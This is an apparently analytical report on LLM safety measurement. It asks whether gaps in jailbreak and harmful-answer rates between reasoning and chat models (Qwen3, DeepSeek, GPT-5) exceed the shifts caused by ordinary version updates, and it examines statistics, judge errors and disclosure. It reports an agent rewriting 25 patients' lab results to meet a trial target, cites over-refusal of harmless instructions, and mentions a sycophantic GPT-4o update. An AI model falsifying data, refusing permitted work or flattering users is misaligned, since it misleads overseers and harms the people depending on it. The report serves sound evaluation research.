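| Reasoning model's update shift | −45.8 | −58.1 to −33.5 |
| Change in the gap | −2.1 | −19.2 to +15.0 |
| **Qwen3, plain prompts** | | |
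| April reasoning gap | +17.5 | +7.4 to +27.6 |
| July reasoning gap | −0.8 | −8.3 to +6.6 |
| Chat model's update shift | −2.5 | −10.5 to +5.5 |
| Reasoning model's update shift | −20.8 | −30.5 to −11.1 |
| Change in the gap | −18.3 | −30.9 to −5.8 |
| **DeepSeek, jailbreak prompts** | | |
| Gap between V3-0324 and R1-0528 | −27.1 | −40.7 to −13.5 |
| Gap between V3.1's modes | −9.4 | −22.2 to +3.5 |
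| Chat model's shift to V3.1 | −32.3 | −45.7 to −18.9 |
| Reasoning model's shift to V3.1 | −14.6 | −27.6 to −1.5 |
| Change in the gap | +17.7 | −1.0 to +36.4 |
| **DeepSeek, plain prompts** | | |
| Gap between V3-0324 and R1-0528 | −0.8 | −12.5 to +10.8 |

The interval for the change in the Qwen3 jailbreak gap runs from a 19-point decrease to a 15-point increase, so the gap may not be as stable as it looked. The near-zero gap between V3-0324 and R1-0528 on plain prompts is also uncertain, because its interval includes gaps of up to 10 points, about as large as those several early studies found between V3 and R1.

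The update shift and the reasoning gap both depend on the April reasoning rate, so the difference between them needs its own interval. Subtracting the April gap from the reasoning model's fall cancels that rate and leaves the April chat rate minus the July reasoning rate. On jailbreak prompts, the fall was larger than the gap by 38.5 points, with a margin of error of 12.5. On plain prompts, it was larger by only 3.3 points, with a margin of 7.9 (own arithmetic), so we can't tell which was larger.

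More prompts would narrow all these intervals, but halving a margin of error takes four times as many. FlagEval would have needed about 350 jailbreak prompts for the margin on the April gap to be as small as the gap itself (own arithmetic).

The prompts may also be less independent than the formula assumes, because the team generated them from a shared list of tactics. A model that resists a tactic in one prompt will probably resist it in the next. If the prompts came in groups of four that always succeeded or failed together, the 96 prompts would give only as much information as 24 independent ones, and every margin would double. The margin on the chat model's 43.7-point fall on jailbreak prompts would then be about 24 points (own arithmetic), so the interval would still exclude zero.

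### Why comparing prompt by prompt is better

Every model in FlagEval's test answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easier than others for any model to refuse, and the formula above counts that variation as noise. A paired analysis removes it by using only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes.

Let b be the number of prompts that got a harmful answer only from the chat model, and c the number that got one only from the reasoning model. With n prompts in total, the gap and its interval are

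(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (c − b)²/n] / n

For the April jailbreak prompts, the totals were 61 and 54, so c − b must be 7. The margin depends on the separate values of b and c, which can't be worked out from the published totals. At one extreme, the reasoning mode failed on all 54 prompts that the chat mode failed on and on 7 more. The margin would then be 5.2 points, and the 7.3-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. At the other extreme, the two modes disagreed on 77 prompts, 42 in one direction and 35 in the other, and the margin would be 17.9 points (own arithmetic). The true margin is probably closer to 5.2 points than to 17.9, since two modes of one checkpoint are likely to fail on the same prompts.

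Like RADE's statistic for changes between versions, this analysis needs each model's outcome on each prompt. For the change in the gap, it needs all four outcomes per prompt. The FlagEval team links to its evaluation data from a project website. If those files contain the individual verdicts, anyone could use them to narrow these intervals without rerunning the models.

### FlagEval's two gradings disagree

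No interval accounts for mistakes in grading. FlagEval's main safety table uses the StrongREJECT rubric. For the reasoning models, the team also had GPT-4.1-mini answer a list of questions about each response, including whether the final answer provides the requested information "exactly in sufficient details".

| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning | Main grading | Second grading |
|---|---|---|
| April | 30.0% | 16.8% |
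| July | 9.2% | 29.7% |
| Update shift (own arithmetic) | −20.8 | +12.9 |

Harmful answers fell by more than two thirds under the main grading, but detailed answers to harmful requests nearly doubled under the second. Both gradings cover the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the conflict. The second grading's rates are consistent with 20 of 119 responses in April and 35 of 118 in July, a rise of 12.9 points with a margin of error of 10.6 (own arithmetic). Each grading on its own would count as evidence of a real change, but in opposite directions.

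The criteria differ in that the second question doesn't cover whether the information is harmful. A long answer that turns a dangerous request into safe advice might therefore get a "yes" on the second question but count as a refusal in the main grading. If the July model wrote more answers of that kind, its second score could rise while its main score fell. Different criteria can produce large disagreements. Magistral-Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, scored 21.7% on the main grading and 63.3% on the second.

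But the other models' results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the two Qwen3 labels may have been swapped in the second table. The second grading gave a higher rate than the main one in 12 of the 13 other rows that appear in both tables, usually by 2 to 6 points. April's Qwen3 is 13.2 points lower on the second grading, and July's is 20.5 points higher. If the labels were swapped, the April model actually scored 29.7% on the second grading, almost the same as its main score of 30.0%, and the July model scored 16.8%, which is 7.6 points above its main score (own arithmetic). Both differences would then be much like those of the other models.

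Another column gives mixed evidence on whether the April and July figures for harmful prompts were swapped. It shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model had stated an answer with certainty after expressing doubt in its reasoning. The April Qwen3 did this more often than the July model on course questions, word puzzles and factual questions, but on harmful prompts the table gives 0.0% for April and 28.0% for July. Swapping those two figures would put April higher on harmful prompts too. However, Alibaba's later Qwen3-Next reasoning model scored 45.4% on harmful prompts, which is closer to the figure reported for July than to the one for April.

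A swap in the main table is less likely, because it would make the April reasoning mode safer than the April chat mode on plain prompts. Yan and colleagues found reasoning less safe in all 12 comparisons of the original Qwen3 models. FlagEval's report doesn't mention the conflict, so a labelling mistake remains a guess. Until the team resolves this, the claim that the update removed the reasoning gap on plain prompts rests on one of two contradictory gradings. The second grading appears to cover only the plain prompts, so the jailbreak results don't have this problem.

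### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, while higher settings give less likely tokens a better chance. The FlagEval team notes that developers recommend high temperatures for reasoning models. The team planned four runs per problem and reports the spread between runs for its other text tests, but not for safety. Every safety rate in a 20-prompt category is a multiple of 5%, as it would be after a single run.

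*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures this randomness most directly. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each across four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. For Qwen3-8B, 12.0% of prompts changed label across five runs at temperature 0, and 18.4% did at temperature 1. When Larsen used only two labels, as FlagEval's rates do, the average share of prompts that changed label across models and temperatures fell from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on how partial help was classified.

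Most of these reversals cancel out in a total. Suppose a fifth of FlagEval's 96 jailbreak prompts were coin flips, which is pessimistic given Larsen's figures. On rerunning both modes, the gap between them would then fall within about 6 points of its long-run average 95% of the time (own arithmetic). Six points is nearly as large as the April jailbreak gap and about a seventh of the update shift. The intervals in the table already include this randomness. Averaging several runs would reduce it without new prompts.

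For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 1 agreed with the majority of five runs on 90.3% of prompts, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. Larsen limited responses to 512 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write, and tested nothing larger than 12 billion parameters. His results may not apply to a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons at length. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in his tests, and FlagEval has no copyright category, so responses to its prompts may be more stable.

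Results vary much more when researchers search for prompts that work. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, three runs of the same automated search against Gemma 2 had success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%. The study compares models with a two-sided permutation test, which reshuffles the runs between two models to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large. With three runs per model, this test can't give a p-value below 0.10, so the study reports the direction of the differences and doesn't claim statistical significance.

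### How many attempts count as one

Some tests count a prompt as successful if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer. If each attempt has the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A harmful request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without rewording them. None succeeded when the model gave one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, 50% succeeded at least once according to a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

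The number of attempts also changes the gap between two models. If one model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and another 15%, the gap is 5 points with a single attempt and about 15 points with ten. With 100 attempts, both rates are almost 100% and the gap nearly disappears (own arithmetic). Two studies can therefore measure different reasoning gaps for the same pair of models and both be correct. This matters less within FlagEval's test, provided the team treated every model the same way.

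### Judges that make different mistakes

A judge's errors matter less for a difference than for a single rate, provided the judge makes them equally often for both models. Let s be the share of harmful answers that it correctly marks as harmful, f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful, and t the true rate. Then

measured rate = f + (s − f) × t

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If s and f are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With s at 90% and f at 10%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8. If f differs between the models, the judge can create a gap that doesn't exist. For example, if both models give harmful answers 10% of the time and s is 90% for both, but f is 10% for the chat model and 20% for the reasoning model, the measured rates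 would be 18% and 27% (own arithmetic).

Studies disagree about how large such errors are. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o called 417 of 3,150 answers from a Llama model unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 478 unsafe, a difference of only about 2 percentage points (own arithmetic). People and GPT-4o were also fairly close on a sample of 300 answers, of which people called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o 150. But similar totals can hide disagreements about individual answers.

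Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Their disagreements mostly went in one direction, so they didn't cancel out. One judge labeled 13.0% of responses as something other than a refusal, and the other labeled 19.6% (own arithmetic). Changing the judge therefore changed this rate by 6.6 points, about as much as the April jailbreak gap. One judge also gave different labels to word-for-word identical answers on 9 of 154 prompts.

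Jailbreak prompts seem harder to grade. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreak conversations, reports success rates for Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that differ by about 30% depending on which of two recent judges graded the answers. For one kind of attack, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when they used StrongREJECT's criteria. In the Gemma study, a larger judge agreed with only 34 of 46 "harmful" labels from a smaller one.

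The most pessimistic result is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them on average only slightly better than chance. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already scored as harmful. The comparison therefore leaves out plain refusals, which are the easiest to grade, and overstates how often judges fail on a whole test. The share of those answers that people also found harmful would still be useful to know, because FlagEval's main grading uses the StrongREJECT rubric, but the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number as 1,437, which is 22% of the total (own arithmetic), and the share as 78%.

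Giving different judges the same instructions may not solve the problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judge models and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their existing one. Judges' accuracy also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are poor at recognizing unsafe advice in areas such as finance, but better at recognizing violence.

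The main worry for a reasoning gap is that judges treat reasoning models' answers differently because the answers are longer or come with written reasoning. The evidence on length is mixed. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds the same average harmfulness score, to two decimals, for short and much longer refusals. That suggests judges don't reward wordy refusals, but the comparison doesn't cover long harmful answers. On general writing and research tasks, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that judges became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of six datasets, but not on at least one of the others.

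Visible reasoning has a clearer effect. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025), removing the written reasoning from a response worsened its safety score even when the final answer was identical. In DeepSeek's HarmBench results, by contrast, R1's unsafe rate was 23 points higher when the judge could read the reasoning (own arithmetic). Showing the judge the reasoning can therefore distort the measured gap between reasoning and chat models in either direction. The measured safety change from updating a reasoning model is less affected, because the old and new checkpoints both write out their reasoning.

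### Where the model ran

Hosting is a bigger problem for the DeepSeek comparisons than for the Qwen3 ones, because the FlagEval team ran DeepSeek's models on a mixture of services and doesn't specify which model ran where. Providers can add filters or hidden instructions, or compress the weights to save memory. Some of the measured difference between the old and new DeepSeek checkpoints may therefore come from hosting rather than training.

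FlagEval didn't measure how much hosting affected its results. The effect can be large. In DeepSeek's tests, its risk control system cut R1's unsafe rate on jailbreak prompts by about 82 points (own arithmetic). Ordinary differences between machines probably have a much smaller effect, but they exist even without a filter. When Larsen ran Qwen2.5-7B five times on the same kind of hardware at temperature zero, all five runs gave identical text for only 17.6% of prompts. Running each checkpoint from its published weights, on the same machines with the same settings, would remove most of this uncertainty.

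### Prompts that a later model may have trained on

Contamination mainly affects the measured changes between updates. If Alibaba's safety training in mid-2025 included requests like FlagEval's, both July models could have learned from them, but the April model could not. The gap between the July reasoning and chat models would change little, but the fall since April would partly reflect familiarity with the test.

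The FlagEval team's new prompts guard only against "sample-level contamination", in which a model has already seen the same items. A model could still have learned from similar requests in HarmBench or from the published jailbreak tactics.

Nobody has measured how much this affected the Qwen3 results, but the Gemma study shows roughly how much a familiar set of attacks can understate a newer model's weaknesses. Attacks developed against the three older generations got harmful answers from Gemma 4 only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, while attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time, a difference of about 10 points (own arithmetic). An error of that size in the July rates would explain only a small part of Qwen3's 44-point fall, but it would be larger than either jailbreak reasoning gap.

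## Do other model lines change as much from one version to the next?

Some do. Between August and November 2025, OpenAI's updates to the chat version of GPT-5 lowered its rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts by 29 percentage points, which closed its entire gap with the reasoning version. In two independent studies of other model lines, the average change between versions was about 8 points, up or down. Part of that change is noise, and many of the newer versions may have new base models.

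### GPT-5's chat model caught up with its reasoning model

OpenAI offers GPT-5 as a chat model (GPT-5 Instant) and a reasoning model (GPT-5 Thinking). The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives scores for three versions of the chat model, from 15 August, 3 October and November, when it became GPT-5.1, and for two versions of the reasoning model. The same tests therefore measure both the gap between the reasoning and chat models and the changes from one version to the next, as in FlagEval's Qwen3 results.

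OpenAI uses a language model to grade answers and reports the share that do not break its policies. The table shows the unsafe rate, which is the share that do, so lower is safer. The first row averages 11 categories, including harassment, extremism and self-harm. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

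| Unsafe rate (own arithmetic) | Instant, August | Instant, October | 5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | 5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 categories | 18.0% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 31.7% | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% | 53.4% | 31.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% | 18.8% | 21.5% |

The next table gives the gaps and shifts I calculated, in percentage points. OpenAI lists only one version of GPT-5 Thinking before November, so the August and October gaps both use that version's score.

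| | Gap, August | Gap, October | Gap, November | Chat shift, Aug–Oct | Chat shift, Oct–Nov | Reasoning shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 categories | −11.0 | −3.0 | +1.4 | −8.0 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −29.1 | −12.4 | +0.9 | −16.7 | −12.6 | +0.7 |
| Mental health | −21.5 | +47.8 | +19.9 | −69.3 | +6.1 | −21.8 |
| Emotional reliance | −12.4 | +17.4 | +16.0 | −29.8 | +4.1 | +2.7 |

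In August, GPT-5's reasoning model was safer than its chat model on all four measures. By November, the chat model was safer on all four, though by only about 1 point on two of them. Whether reasoning appeared to make GPT-5 safer therefore depended on when the two models were compared.

The mental health gap changed most, from −21.5 to +47.8 points in seven weeks, entirely because the chat model changed. OpenAI had aimed the October update at mental health conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. The October gap therefore mostly reflects which of the two models had received this training.

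GPT-5.1 Instant can decide to reason before it answers, so it is not purely a chat model. Some of its 12.6-point improvement on jailbreak prompts since October could come from that ability. The 16.7-point improvement before October probably came from something else, because OpenAI presents the ability as new in GPT-5.1.

The reasoning model changed little on average but more in some categories. Its unsafe rate rose by 6.8 points on harassment and 5.2 points on sexual content involving minors (own arithmetic). OpenAI acknowledges "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and sexual content.

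OpenAI does not disclose whether any of these versions share a base model. The October update was probably a change in post-training, because seven weeks is a short time to replace a base model, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

The chat model's later versions seem to have changed less, and not always for the better. OpenAI reports that both GPT-5.2 models generally matched or outperformed their GPT-5.1 counterparts. It also reports that GPT-5.3 Instant's average score was better than GPT-5.1 Instant's but worse than GPT-5.2 Instant's. It found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant except on gore and sexual content. The large shifts of autumn 2025 may therefore be unusual even for this model line.

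An update can also make a chat model worse in ways these tests do not measure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, within days of release because it had made the model excessively flattering. Such a change might not affect the harmful-response rate at all, since a model can flatter its users and still refuse every dangerous request.

### The same GPT-5 versions scored differently two weeks apart

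OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 16 days before the GPT-5.1 addendum, had already compared the August and October chat models. Some scores for the same two versions differ widely between the two documents. The August model's unsafe rate on emotional reliance is 49.3% in the earlier addendum and 31.2% in the GPT-5.1 addendum, a difference of 18.1 points (own arithmetic).

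The jailbreak results differ even more between the two documents. In the earlier one, OpenAI divides the prompts into four categories, and the August model's unsafe rate is between 3.3% and 7.4% in each. Both documents show an improvement from August to October, but it is at most 3.1 points in the earlier one and 16.7 points in the later one (own arithmetic). Both tests adapt StrongREJECT, so OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the attacks or the grading between the two documents.

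The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built its policy tests, called Production Benchmarks, around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model will score poorly on a collection of its own failures, and its successor will usually do better on them even if it makes just as many mistakes on other requests. If most of the failures came from the August chat model, this selection would also have made the reasoning model look better by comparison.

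Outsiders cannot check how much this matters, because the GPT-5.1 addendum does not give the number of prompts in each category and they need it to calculate confidence intervals. Willison complains that OpenAI gives almost no detail about the Production Benchmarks beyond the category names.

OpenAI also compared the models in real conversations before the GPT-5.1 launch. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking in the difficult test conversations but better with real users, a result OpenAI reports with high statistical confidence.

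Grading mistakes can look like regressions too. OpenAI traced a low GPT-5.5 score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

### Across many model lines, safety rises and falls

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. Each of its 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the agent to meet the target and one that only makes the target attractive. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 met the target by rewriting the lab results of 25 patients who did not qualify.

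The study ran old and new versions from nine model lines through the same scenarios. Four judge models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as misconduct. At least three judges agreed on whether a run counted as misconduct in 96.5% of runs, but no person checked their scores. The table gives the misconduct rates the study reports, along with the changes between versions and their 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

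| Versions | Old | New | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
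| MiniMax-M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Misconduct fell in five model lines and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce. The average change is +1.3 points, or 8.4 points if direction is ignored (own calculation).

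The 8.4-point average overstates how much the models changed, because random rises and falls don't cancel out in an average of absolute shifts. Even if none of the nine true rates had changed, we would expect an average absolute shift of about 5 points, given intervals this wide (own arithmetic). This noise also inflates any baseline for the reasoning gap that uses absolute update shifts, especially when the test is small.

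The misconduct rate also doesn't reflect changes in severity that leave a run on the same side of the cut-off at 3. GLM's rate fell by only 5.4 points, but its average severity score fell from 1.96 to 0.92 out of 5, a statistically significant drop.

Changes in resistance to adversarial prompts were similar in size. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compares two generations of four model families that accept both text and images, and the mean absolute change between generations was 7.5 points. The study used 726 prompts written by 26 professional testers, half text only and half with an image. People gave the answers 82,256 ratings.

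| Versions | Attack success, old | Attack success, new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The overall change for GPT combines a rise in attack success from 9% to 27% on prompts with images and a fall from 30% to 26% on text alone. But these figures come from the study's appendix, and its main text gives GPT-4o's text-only rate as 4.3%, not 30%. If the main text is correct, the text-only rate rose by about 22 points (own arithmetic) instead of falling by 4. The study also used 17 raters for the old models and 12 for the new ones, so a change in how strictly people graded could account for part of any shift.

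In a third study, newer models were generally safer. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They turned reasoning off wherever the model allowed it, so their results mostly compare chat models with each other. Violation rates fell steadily with release date for GPT and Claude, and less consistently for Gemini and Qwen.

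GPT's newer versions did better in the hospital-robot tests but worse on ODCV-Bench and in the study with images. The studies cover different versions, so these results do not contradict each other, but they show that a change measured on one kind of task does not reliably predict the change on another. Even within ODCV-Bench, two scenarios with nearly identical data-analysis tasks had misconduct rates of 66.7% when the agent was preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal.

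Some of the improvement for the hospital robot came with more refusals of harmless instructions. Among the seven Claude models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, those with lower violation rates tended to refuse more of these instructions (correlation −0.89). Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them. The Gemini models showed a similar pattern.

### Why a new generation does not isolate post-training

A new model generation can differ from the last in base model, size, design and post-training, and its safety score reflects all of these together. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B have different numbers of parameters, as do Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large, so neither pair can share base weights. For most of the other pairs, the studies do not establish whether the base model changed. The ODCV-Bench paper explicitly rules out using the benchmark for causal claims about training.

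Two models of different sizes in the same family can differ almost as much as successive versions of a model typically do. OpenAI's gpt-oss model with 120 billion parameters misbehaved in 29 of 80 ODCV-Bench runs, and the one with 20 billion parameters misbehaved in 23 of 80. The difference is 7.5 percentage points (own arithmetic), close to the average change of 8.4 points for new versions.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports that an automated search for effective attacks on Google's Gemma models succeeded 21.3% of the time against the first generation, 19.0% against the second, 33.7% against the third and 12.3% against the fourth. The success rate rose by 14.7 percentage points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, then fell by 21.3 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. A single shift like these can have many explanations.

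Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images, and the study suggests that this redesign may have disrupted the model's safety training. Gemma 4 also processes images and was the safest of the four, so the decline was not an inevitable result of the redesign. Different training data, a different post-training recipe, or greater capability could also explain the decline, because a more capable model can give more useful answers to the attacks that get through. The tested models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations.

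The Gemma shifts were smaller without the search. Without it, Gemma 2 gave harmful answers to 400 HarmBench prompts 5.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4. Those are shifts of +6.1 and −6.7 points, each with a margin of error of just under 4 points (own arithmetic, treating the prompts as independent). The search more than doubled the first shift and tripled the second, but it had only three runs per model.

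The topics on which the models were vulnerable also changed between versions. Attacks on cybercrime topics succeeded 83.3% of the time against Gemma 3 but 1.9% of the time against Gemma 4. Attacks on misinformation topics succeeded 52.8% of the time against Gemma 4, up from 16.7% against Gemma 2, so someone worried about misinformation could reasonably regard Gemma 4 as less safe than Gemma 2.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 may not be between two chat models. OpenAI describes the model available to developers through its API as the reasoning version of GPT-5 and lists GPT-4o as the predecessor of the chat version. The study with images used developers' APIs, so its 8-point rise for GPT probably reflects both the update and the difference between reasoning and chat models. OpenAI had also changed its safety training by then, and it says that all GPT-5 models use "safe-completions",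 its latest method for preventing disallowed content.

Models adapted for medicine come closer to isolating the effect of post-training. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 such models with the general-purpose models they started from. The medical version had a lower violation rate in seven of the 14 pairs, and the average difference was only −3.4 points. The extra training made some models safer and others less safe, though its purpose was to add medical knowledge. However, these models are not successive releases in one line, so they do not show how much a developer's own updates usually change safety.

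### What developers disclose about their updates

Most large developers publish enough to show that safety scores have changed, but not why. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare successive versions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 compares it with earlier Opus models, and Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in safety and refusals since Gemini 3 Pro.

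The companies reveal much less about changes to models already in use. Eight of the nine keep a public change log, but only two flag changes that matter for safety. One person scored all nine companies, though a second researcher checked the evidence afterwards.

It is also hard to tell which version a published score describes. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of nine companies, only Anthropic names the exact version it tested in a form customers can request, and even Anthropic takes some results from other internal versions. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. Six have terms of service that restrict or could discourage independent testing.

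A score can change without any new training, because companies can alter the hidden instructions, the filters or the system that decides which model answers a request. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users. Microsoft's Azure service filters content from OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's developer service does not apply that filter. When a model is available only through a company's service, outsiders cannot separate these effects from those of post-training.

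The table groups the comparisons by what is known about the base model. Only one comparison has a documented shared base and safety measurements from before and after the update, and the rate on that test stayed close to 100%, which left little room for a large change. The largest shifts on jailbreak prompts are in the group with undisclosed bases.

| Comparison | Test | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
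| **Documented post-training updates** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 to R1-0528 | CAISI, jailbreak | Between −6 and 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3-0324 | No shared test | Unknown |
| **Base undisclosed or not established** | | |
| Qwen3-235B, April to July 2025, chat | FlagEval, jailbreak | −43.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, April to July 2025, reasoning | FlagEval, jailbreak | −45.8 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August to October 2025 | OpenAI, jailbreak | −16.7 |
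| GPT-5 Instant (October) to GPT-5.1 Instant | OpenAI, jailbreak | −12.6 |
| GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking | OpenAI, jailbreak | +0.7 |
| Eight of the nine pairs in ODCV-Bench | Agent misconduct | −11.8 to +22.8 |
| **New base, size or generation** | | |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 to V3.1, chat | FlagEval, jailbreak | −32.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 to V3.1, reasoning | FlagEval, jailbreak | −14.6 |
| Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 | Automated attack search | +14.7 |
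| Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 | Automated attack search | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | Agent misconduct | +4.5 |
| Four pairs of models that accept images | Adversarial prompts | −7 to +10 |

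## How can the effect of reasoning be separated from the effect of an update?

No published comparison completely separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of an update, but some come much closer than comparisons of whatever models developers release. Turning on reasoning in four small Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised their rate of harmful answers by about 2 to 9 percentage points. In the Olmo 3 line, further reinforcement learning raised one reasoning model's safety score by 15 points, which was two and a half times the gap between it and the chat model after that training.

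### Why a large update shift weakens the inference

The argument for using updates as a baseline has four steps.

1. A chat model and a reasoning model from one base differ in whether they reason, but also in the rest of their post-training, such as the amount of safety data. The reasoning gap adds all these effects together.
2. Two successive chat models both answer directly, so the update shift between them shows how far the rest of post-training can move a score.
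3. If that shift is as large as the reasoning gap, the rest of post-training could have produced the whole gap.
4. The gap alone is then weak evidence that reasoning made the model less safe.

How weak the evidence is depends on the size of the other effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning adds either 10 points or nothing to the harmful-response rate, and that other differences in post-training move the gap between the reasoning and chat models up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A 10-point gap is then only about 1.6 times as likely if reasoning matters as if it doesn't. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would be about 260 times as likely (own arithmetic, assuming a normal distribution).

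### What a handful of updates can show

Very few updates have scores on the same test as a reasoning gap, which limits what any comparison can prove. Suppose a gap is larger than all four update shifts measured on its test. If reasoning made no difference and the five numbers were interchangeable, the gap would still be the largest one time in five, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.2. With n shifts the minimum is 1/(n + 1), so reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 shifts.

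*FlagEval Findings Report* gives four shifts for each kind of prompt, two from Qwen3 and two from DeepSeek. On plain prompts, the April Qwen3 gap of 17.5 points is larger than three of the shifts but smaller than the reasoning model's 20.8-point fall, so the p-value is 0.4. On jailbreak prompts, the April gap of 7.3 points is smaller than all four shifts, so the p-value is 1 (own arithmetic).

Even these figures are too favorable, because a chat model and a reasoning model updated at the same time tend to shift together, as both Qwen3 models did on jailbreak prompts. If the two shifts in each pair were always identical, there would be only two independent shifts, and the limit would be 1 in 3.

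### Objections to the baseline

Developers make updates on purpose, so the shifts they cause aren't random noise. For example, the 69-point fall in GPT-5's unsafe rate on mental health after OpenAI's targeted October update is a poor guide to what an untargeted change would do. This is a fair criticism of the one-in-five calculation, which treats all the differences as interchangeable. It weakens the general argument less, because developers also choose a reasoning model's safety training on purpose. The baseline only has to show that such choices can move a score by as much as the gap between reasoning and chat models.

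A more serious problem is that an update shift includes changes that cancel out of the gap. Two models released together may share a new safety policy and new safety data. Their scores can be written as

chat score = shared part + chat model's own part

reasoning score = shared part + effect of reasoning + reasoning model's own part

Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part, leaving the effect of reasoning plus the difference between the two models' own parts. An update shift, however, includes any change in the shared part, so comparing it with a gap between models of the same date can make that gap look more doubtful than it is.

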